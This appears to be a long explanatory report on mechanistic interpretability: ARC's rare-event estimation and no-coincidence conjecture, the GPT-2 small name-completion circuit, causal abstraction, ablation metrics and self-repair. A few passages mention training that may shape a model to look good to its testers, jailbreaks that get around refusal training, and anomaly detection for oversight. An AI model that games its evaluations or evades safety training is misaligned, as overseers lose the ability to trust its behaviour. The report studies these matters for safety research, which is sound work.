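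The center turned part of this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. In a circuit that works on 3n bits, call an input a match if both it and its output end in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros. In a circuit that scrambles bits at random, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a match, so we would expect about 1,024 matches, and the chance of finding none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has no matches, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

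The conjecture is that every circuit without a match has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check. The program must also reject 99% of random circuits, whatever explanation it is given. If it had to reject every circuit that has a match, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

The conjecture remains open. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A later post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. The center has said that a refutation might lead it to doubt that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change its research direction.

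### How cumulant propagation works

The center's most developed mechanistic method is *cumulant propagation*, which tracks the distribution of a network's activations from layer to layer. *Cumulants* are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances, which measure how much values spread out, and covariances, which measure how they vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from one.

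A very small network can show the steps. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first layer replaces negative values with zero:

a = max(x₁, 0)  
b = max(x₂, 0)

The next neuron calculates u = a − b and outputs max(u, 0). To find its average output, we first work out from the Gaussian curve that a and b each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. It follows that u has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If u were Gaussian, the average output would be

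√0.682 / √(2π) ≈ 0.329

The true average is 0.282, so this estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because u is not Gaussian, and is exactly zero a quarter of the time. Its third cumulant is zero because its distribution is symmetric, but its fourth is 0.559. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is still 11% too high.

The method works better in wide networks, where each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions. If the weights are random, these totals are close to Gaussian, so a few cumulants describe them well.

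*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to simple layered networks with random weights and n neurons in each layer. The algorithm uses a given network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. It updates the cumulants by an exact rule when the network multiplies by weights and adds. When the network applies a function such as max(z, 0), the algorithm rewrites the function as a series of polynomials and drops the smaller terms. It tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width of an already wide network cuts the squared error to about an eighth.

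This accuracy required two adjustments. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n in a network of width n, or 1/16 at width 256, so terms containing high powers of it are tiny. But a neuron's variance, its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, and dropping the terms that contain its powers would cause a large error. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. They also track one extra total when K is odd. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as width increased.

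### Results for random networks

A sampler needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε² on a network of width n, because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and only when the target accuracy is high enough that a sampler would need on the order of n² runs or more. The result holds only up to constant factors, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

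They therefore also tested the algorithm on networks of width 256 that use max(z, 0), and compared its answers with averages from about 17 billion runs. With two hidden layers, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four, the factor was about 10 to 100, and in some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware.

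The rare-event results are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed four-layer networks so that the last hidden layer would output 1 if its total exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm was given about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its typical error was under 30%. With 5,695 runs, sampling has only about a 1% chance of producing such an event, and if one occurs, the resulting estimate will be about 100 times too high. The algorithm remained better than sampling and three other methods until the probability fell to about two in a hundred million. Jones and colleagues also forecast events too rare to appear in tests, but they did so by extending a pattern in the test results, whereas this method needs no test results.

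The center hopes to use such estimates in training. If training relies on sampled inputs, the sample may never include one that leads to a rare disaster, and then the model can't learn to avoid it. With an accurate estimate of the disaster's probability, the weights could be adjusted to reduce that probability. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without sampling any inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

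### Why the result does not cover trained networks

All these accuracy results are for untrained networks with random weights. A trained network can depend on very specific combinations of inputs. For example, it might react only when 40 particular bits are all 1. That behavior may depend on a 40-way relationship, which a method that tracks cumulants only up to order 4 would miss. The results therefore show that calculation can beat sampling on some networks, but not that it can do so on a network that has learned a useful task.

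The Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update an explanation each time training changes the weights. In November 2025 the center reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns, but had not solved the problem. Winer wrote in June 2026 that the center didn't fully understand any nontrivial example of identifying a network's structure and using it in an estimate.

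### Proofs about small trained networks

Earlier work had used explanations of trained networks to prove facts about them, though only for very small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

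The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They could do this without understanding the network by running all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. To shorten the proof, they used facts about the mechanism, such as that the order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses these to bound the accuracy on the rest. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, of which three show the tradeoff:

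| Proof strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and there was some evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation.

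Shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because no explanation covers everything in the network. A proof has to allow for the largest errors the unexplained parts could cause, although in practice their errors are small and may cancel out. In a larger network, these worst-case errors can build up until the proof guarantees almost nothing. The center's estimators avoid this by treating the errors as independent unless there is a reason not to. The resulting estimates are usually more realistic, but they come without a guarantee.

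### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) as depending on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behavior of neural networks. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it was. Training finds complex behaviors automatically, so if the second bet is right, a similar process might be able to find their explanations.

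Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses people at nearly everything. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that are too hard for sampling. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance the center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

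The 10% is a personal judgment by the head of the organization. Success would be valuable enough to justify trying despite the long odds. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

The main evidence for the riskier bet is that mathematicians have explained thousands of surprising patterns that they first found by hand. This record may be too favorable, because explained patterns are more likely to become well known. It also doesn't show that explanations will stay practical for networks with trillions of weights.

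### Obfuscation, cost and real-world inputs

The center has been open about objections. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. One serious difficulty is that, as Winer notes, most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, an analyst with only the weights could do little better than someone testing the network.

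Winer proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. That might work for a developer, but not for someone who receives only the finished weights. It is also unclear whether ordinary training ever hides structure this thoroughly.

Finding an explanation by watching training also takes computing time. The center hopes it will take no more than about as much as training the model, which would roughly double the total. It has not shown that this is possible for a large model. The explanation might also be as long as the list of weights and impossible for a person to read, since the center wants an algorithm to use it. Most interpretability researchers instead aim for partial explanations that people can understand.

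Another difficulty is that nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask for homework help or relationship advice. Wu and colleagues did not face this problem because they specified their input distribution exactly. Winer accepts that for real-world inputs this information has to come from samples. Sampling is justified here because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but nothing has shaped people's questions in that way. Attackers are an exception, because they write prompts to defeat a particular model.

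Even for ordinary inputs, the calculation depends on what we assume about their distribution. Suppose we have 100 measurements from a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1 and want to know how often values exceed 3. If the true average is 0, they do so 0.135% of the time, but 87% of the time a set of 100 measurements will contain no such values. If we instead estimate the average from the measurements, with a typical error of 0.1, we can calculate a frequency between about 0.10% and 0.19%. But this is reliable only if the distribution is still Gaussian above 3, where we probably have no measurements to check it.

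If people start using a model in a new way, both sampled and calculated estimates based on their old questions may be wrong. For such cases, the center hopes to develop *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would flag when a model produces an apparently good result through a different mechanism than usual. Winer writes that nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

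## What intervention experiments establish about a network's mechanism

Calculation from weights has so far worked only for small or random networks, so researchers who study a trained language model usually propose a mechanism and test it by changing the model's activations. The best-known proposal explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

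### The name-completion circuit

Wang and colleagues made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A simple algorithm gives the right answer: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads carry it out:

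| Heads | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition through the word after the first "John" |
| Inhibition | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
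| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if researchers disable the name movers |

The researchers found the heads by working backward from the output. They first ran each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated, and saved the activations. Then they ran the original sentence and replaced one head's activation with the saved one, only along a single route, such as the direct route to the output. This technique, *path patching*, separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. Only a few heads, including the name movers, had a large direct effect on the scores. The researchers then patched the routes into the name movers, which led them to the inhibition heads, and they repeated this step back to the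 start of the sentence.

Other experiments tested what each group does. The inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' output from sentences that reversed one signal or both. Let p be 1 if the position signal is normal and −1 if it is reversed, and let t be the same for the name signal, with 0 for an unrelated name. The results roughly fit

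score difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

so position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, which means that the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Finally, they ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its activations with their averages over the three-name sentences. These averages keep the grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. The circuit alone still produced 87% of the full model's score difference. (They left the blocks of neurons in place, and the model can't do the task if all the blocks after the first layer are disabled.)

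The circuit failed a harder test. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads. But a deliberate search found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the model's whole score difference, so the circuit leaves out something the model uses for the task.

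### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a more general way to test whether a network follows a given algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two, stores their sum at location L, and then adds the third. We run it on 4, 5 and 6, save the activations at L, and copy them into L during a run on 1, 2 and 3. If we are right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

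This *interchange intervention* is activation patching with a definite prediction attached. For two inputs a and b, the prediction is

N(a; L ← L(b)) = C(a; S ← S(b))

N is the network, C is a simple causal model of the algorithm, and S is the variable for the sum of the first two numbers. If equations like this hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, C is a causal abstraction of N, which means that matching changes to C and N always have matching results. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such interventions with matching results.

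A network can give all the right answers and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that correctly computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are true. There are four possible combinations of inputs, which form 16 ordered pairs, and the proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 possible interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

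A low score can also mean that researchers looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give another "and" network, with two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose h₁ stores the first input, x₁. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. If we replace h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, both inputs should count as true. But h₁ + h₂ is then only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The first input is spread over both neurons, and 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, apart from rounding. If we instead exchange this combination and a similar one for x₂ between runs, our predictions of the network's answers are 100% accurate.

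Geiger and colleagues developed an automatic search for such combinations, but the test becomes worthless if the search has too much freedom. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if researchers may use any reversible translation between activations and the algorithm's variables. Roughly, a complicated enough translation can do the computation itself. In one experiment, they matched language models with random weights to the name-completion algorithm with 100% accuracy, although an untrained model can't complete the sentences.

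High accuracy is therefore evidence of a mechanism only if the translation is simple, such as the weighted sums above. Nobody has a principled rule for how simple it must be. But Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed, which suggests that the test can still detect something real about the network.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

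In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) grade claims about networks on Judea Pearl's three-rung scale. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

On the lowest rung, *association*, researchers find that activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal, as air pressure affects both barometer readings and storms.

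In an intervention experiment, researchers change some of a model's activations and observe its behavior. If the model refuses requests more often, they have shown that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't establish that they found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

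A *counterfactual* claim, on the top rung, is about a single case. For example, a jailbreak succeeded on this prompt, but the model would have refused if a certain activation had been different. Even if that claim is true, extending it to other prompts requires a causal model of how the network's parts interact.

Researchers can repeat a network's run exactly with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a placebo instead of the drug. Joshi and colleagues argue that checking a counterfactual this way still requires someone to specify what else stays fixed. For example, what GPT-2 small would have answered without its name mover heads depends on whether the backup heads are allowed to respond.

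In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

Calling a component *the* mechanism because patching it changes the output is a common overstatement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound-classifying network on a recording of rain and patched in one block's activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching any one of the first three blocks was enough to change the answer to "vacuum cleaner", so none of the three can be the only block that affects the answer.

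Showing by intervention that a component matters is also easier than showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing apparently disrupted other regions that depend on this one, so the immediate effect didn't reliably show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by predicting, for each candidate role, which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

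### Many circuits can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either check passes. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

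The researchers found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both reached 100% accuracy, and between them they fit the network in 159 ways. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

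It is unclear how common this is in large language models, where nobody can list all the candidates. For prediction, though, the number of explanations matters less than whether they disagree. All the perfect circuits for "exclusive or" give the same answers to its four possible inputs. Williams and colleagues argue that people should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it is the one true division. That standard is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone choose between two circuits that agree on every tested prompt and differ on the next one, which is the same problem Goodman raised with "green" and "grue".

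### Different ablations, different scores

The 87% score for the name-completion circuit also depends on how researchers measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other reasonable methods, such as ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads, or replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of with averages. Some methods gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Even with one method, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

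Some of this variation arises because different kinds of ablation test different things, so they can correctly give different results. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its mechanism was known. It calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys that information, but replacing them with activations from another input changes nothing, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the first test. Three automatic search methods recovered the right circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define it and to search for it.

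### From tested prompts to new ones

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to look for prompts the model would get wrong. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, a second "Mary" should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

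Errors increased as forecast, though Wang and colleagues admit that people could have found these examples without the circuit. The simple algorithm poorly predicted how many errors there would be. It drops every repeated name, which leaves no names to choose from in these examples, yet the model still preferred the right name 77% of the time.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated how the model does this. The model reuses all 26 heads and adds ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. The original circuit, run on its own, would have misled a forecaster. Its score difference was 2.72 on their version of these prompts, compared with 2.12 for the full model, and 3.17 with a third "Mary", compared with 1.23 for the full model. The ablation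 had cut the routes from the extra "Marys", so the circuit could not detect the repeated name, which is what causes the full model's errors.

Researchers can try all 32 interventions on a network that computes "and", but they can try only a sample on a language model. Suppose 1,000 interchange interventions, on random pairs of sentences from the 15 templates, all give the predicted result. By the rule of three, the failure rate for such pairs is probably below 0.3%. This limit doesn't cover sentences with a second "Mary".

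To extend the result to new prompts, researchers need a reason to think that the model uses the same parts in the same way on those prompts and that nothing else interferes. They could repeat the interventions on the new prompts, but running those prompts would already show them the model's answers, which is a version of the extrapolator's circle. Testing the parts in other settings partly avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues calculated from the name movers' weights what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. In more than 95% of 1,000 samples, that name was among the top five candidates, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also ran the model on random sequences of tokens, and two of the duplicate-token heads still attended strongly to earlier occurrences of the same token. These tests are a reason to expect the heads to work the same way in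 unfamiliar sentences, but they don't show how the rest of the model will affect the answer.

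## Self-repair and backup components as a limit on counterfactual prediction

Even when the inputs stay the same, removing parts one at a time can be misleading about which ones matter. Suppose a system outputs 1 if part A or part B is working. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 1 because the other still works. Someone who tries only these two removals will conclude that neither part matters and may predict that the system would still output 1 without both, when it would actually output 0.

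A neural network can easily contain such a system. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the formula

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

where x and y are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 unless both are 0. When researchers built a tiny transformer with two attention heads combined in this way, none of the three automatic search methods they tried identified both heads.

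There are too many combinations of parts to test them all, which limits the obvious remedy of removing several parts at once. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about nine quadrillion sets of eleven.

Restoring disabled parts is a less demanding way to find backups. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when either A or B can produce the output, disabling both and then restoring one at a time identifies both. This test fails when the system needs both A *and* B, because restoring only one does nothing, but removing one part at a time works well in that case. Chen and colleagues therefore use both tests. In the language models they studied, "or" connections typically joined backup routes for the same function, while "and" connections often joined different functions that were all necessary.

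### Two poisoners

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define causes. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a case in which Jane and Julie both poison Bob. If either dose alone was enough to kill Bob, he would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him, so by Lewis's test his death depends on neither poisoning. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers face the same problem because ablating a network component applies Lewis's test to it.

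In *preemption*, one cause acts and a backup would have acted if it hadn't. Suppose Jane poisoned Bob, and Julie would have done it if Jane hadn't. Jane plainly caused the death, but the death doesn't depend on her, because Bob would have died anyway. Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of dependence: the death depends on the poison in Bob's blood, and the poison depends on Jane. But such chains can also mislead, as in Mueller's example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, yet the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, one attention head may influence another that influences the output, even though removing the first head leaves the output unchanged.

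Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory lets us hold other facts fixed while we apply the test. If we fix Julie's dose at zero, Bob's death depends on Jane's dose. The corresponding experiment on a network is to remove one component and then see what happens when we remove another.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the circuit that completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". In the sentence pattern they used, the intact model scored the right name 2.57 above the wrong one, making the right name about 13 times as probable. They then set to zero the outputs of the three name movers, the eight backup name movers, or all eleven.

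| Heads removed | Separate losses added together | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Without the name movers, the score difference fell by only 0.28, and the right name was still about ten times as probable as the wrong one. Someone who added up the eleven separate effects would predict a loss of 0.67 from removing all the heads, but the actual loss was 1.9 times as large.

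The changes inside the model were much larger than the net loss of 0.28. Before the removal, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the score difference. After it, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the other 133 heads' contribution rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The backups therefore supplied only about half of the compensation from the remaining heads. The 133 include the negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score.

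### The Hydra effect

A behavior can partly survive an ablation because other components make up for the loss, which is known as *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup heads, suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer contributing more, and the rest came from late blocks of neurons that normally push down the leading answer but now did so less.

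Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the right token's score and the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

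Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides a transformer's final activations by a measure of their overall size before the model turns them into scores. Removing a head usually makes this divisor smaller, which enlarges the remaining activations. If the right token has a score of 15, enlarging it by 2% adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling made up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

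Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head adds. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. Given this variety, they thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single mechanism.

### How to find a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some ways of searching for backups can't work. A simplified version of their example is

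output = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the main components are present and 0 if they are gone, and b is the backup's activation. When q is 1, the second term is zero, so neither adjusting b nor removing it has any effect. A useless component with the same activation would look identical. When q is 0, the output equals b. A backup like this is therefore impossible to identify from its own activation, the effect of small adjustments to it, and the effect of removing it alone.

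Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, measures each candidate's effect with the main components present and again with them removed. The researcher has to supply the set of main components, S. The score for a candidate u is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z − z_u)

Here z is the list of the model's scores for every possible next token, and the subscripts show what has been removed. E measures the size of a change in those scores as the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by each token's original probability and averaged over the test prompts. This ignores any change that shifts all the scores by the same amount, since that has no effect on the probabilities. A head whose removal has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, while a dormant backup scores high. Testing the 141 heads other than the name movers takes about 280 runs of each prompt.

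With this score, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best of the standard scores from the intact model reached 66.5%, and guessing would give 50%. The ranking depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did about as much damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The score was weaker at the top of the ranking, where only four of the eight known backups were among the first eight heads.

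They then tested whether the chosen heads improved predictions about the edited model. Like Wang and colleagues, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, in this case the name movers. For the circuit without backups, the two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads cut this gap to 0.24. The gap was 0.50 with eight random heads and 0.30 with the known backups. But a circuit can predict one reaction of the model well without containing the right parts. A cruder score, which measured each head's effect only after the removal, cut the gap to 0.18, although only one of its top eight heads was a known backup.

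An experiment that prevented the repair provides better evidence. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. This lowered the score difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

The proof covers only certain measurements of single components, and real backups are not completely dormant. In the intact model, they tend to be active when the name movers are, and a ranking of heads based on this alone reached 93%. A ranking by how strongly each head attended to the right name reached 96%. Someone who understood what name movers do could therefore have picked out likely backups without removing anything.

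It is unclear how well the method works on other circuits, because none of them has a documented list of backups. The score agreed with a separate measure of each head's contribution to repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the removed signal in proportion to its strength, and that nothing switches on afterward. A single ablation can't test this because it shows the model's behavior at only one signal strength, so they varied the strength gradually.

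They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one fact, as "The Colosseum is in Rome" differs from "The Colosseum is in Paris", and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a *dose* λ of their normal signal. At λ = 1 they have their original values, at λ = −1 they have the values from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. The researchers then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

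E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is how much the contribution changes with the signal. For one neuron in the Mistral model, both are about −0.4. This neuron normally lowers the right verdict's lead by 0.8. If researchers neutralize the signal, it lowers the lead by only 0.4, and if they reverse the signal, it has almost no effect. The neuron opposes a weaker signal less, and someone who compared only the normal and neutral cases might mistake this for the neuron starting to help.

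Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight*. They examined 81 later components, each a single neuron or another fixed direction in the model's weights. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. They chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other components. The size of γ was partly predictable from the weights, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between it and how closely a component's input weights matched the direction in which the main neurons write. This measure doesn't show whether γ is positive or negative.

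To test the line, they fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The line explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the new doses lay between the old ones, where any smooth curve would have done reasonably well. Joining neighboring measurements gave smaller errors than the line did, so the real responses must bend a little. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line fails. The study also tested these four models on only one task.

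Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on name completion in GPT-2 small, where they could test ten later heads. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, −0.89, and none of the others was steeper than −0.13.

### Whether backups switch on

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. In the formula q + (1 − q)b, with b equal to 1, removing the backup lowers the value by 1 − q. This drop is linear in q with a slope of −1, so a component can be completely dormant in the intact model and still follow the linear law. The accounts would conflict if backups did nothing until the main signal fell below some threshold.

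Gong and colleagues' own measurements show no threshold. They weakened the name movers in steps and measured the average extra loss from then removing one backup:

| Reduction in the name movers' output | Extra loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The loss rises by about 0.014 at each step. But the idea that compensating parts already oppose the right answer fits the negative name movers better than the backups. Removing all eight backups from the intact model lowers performance by 0.30, so together they were already helping, though less than they do when the name movers are removed.

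When a response is gradual, a forecaster can use a weak intervention to estimate the effect of a strong one. Extending the first step in the table, from 0.047 to 0.062, gives 0.107 for complete removal, close to the measured 0.104. This method is less accurate for the whole model. The score difference fell by 0.081 at the first step, which suggests a total loss of 0.32, but the loss in this experiment was 0.23.

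### Edited networks and unusual inputs

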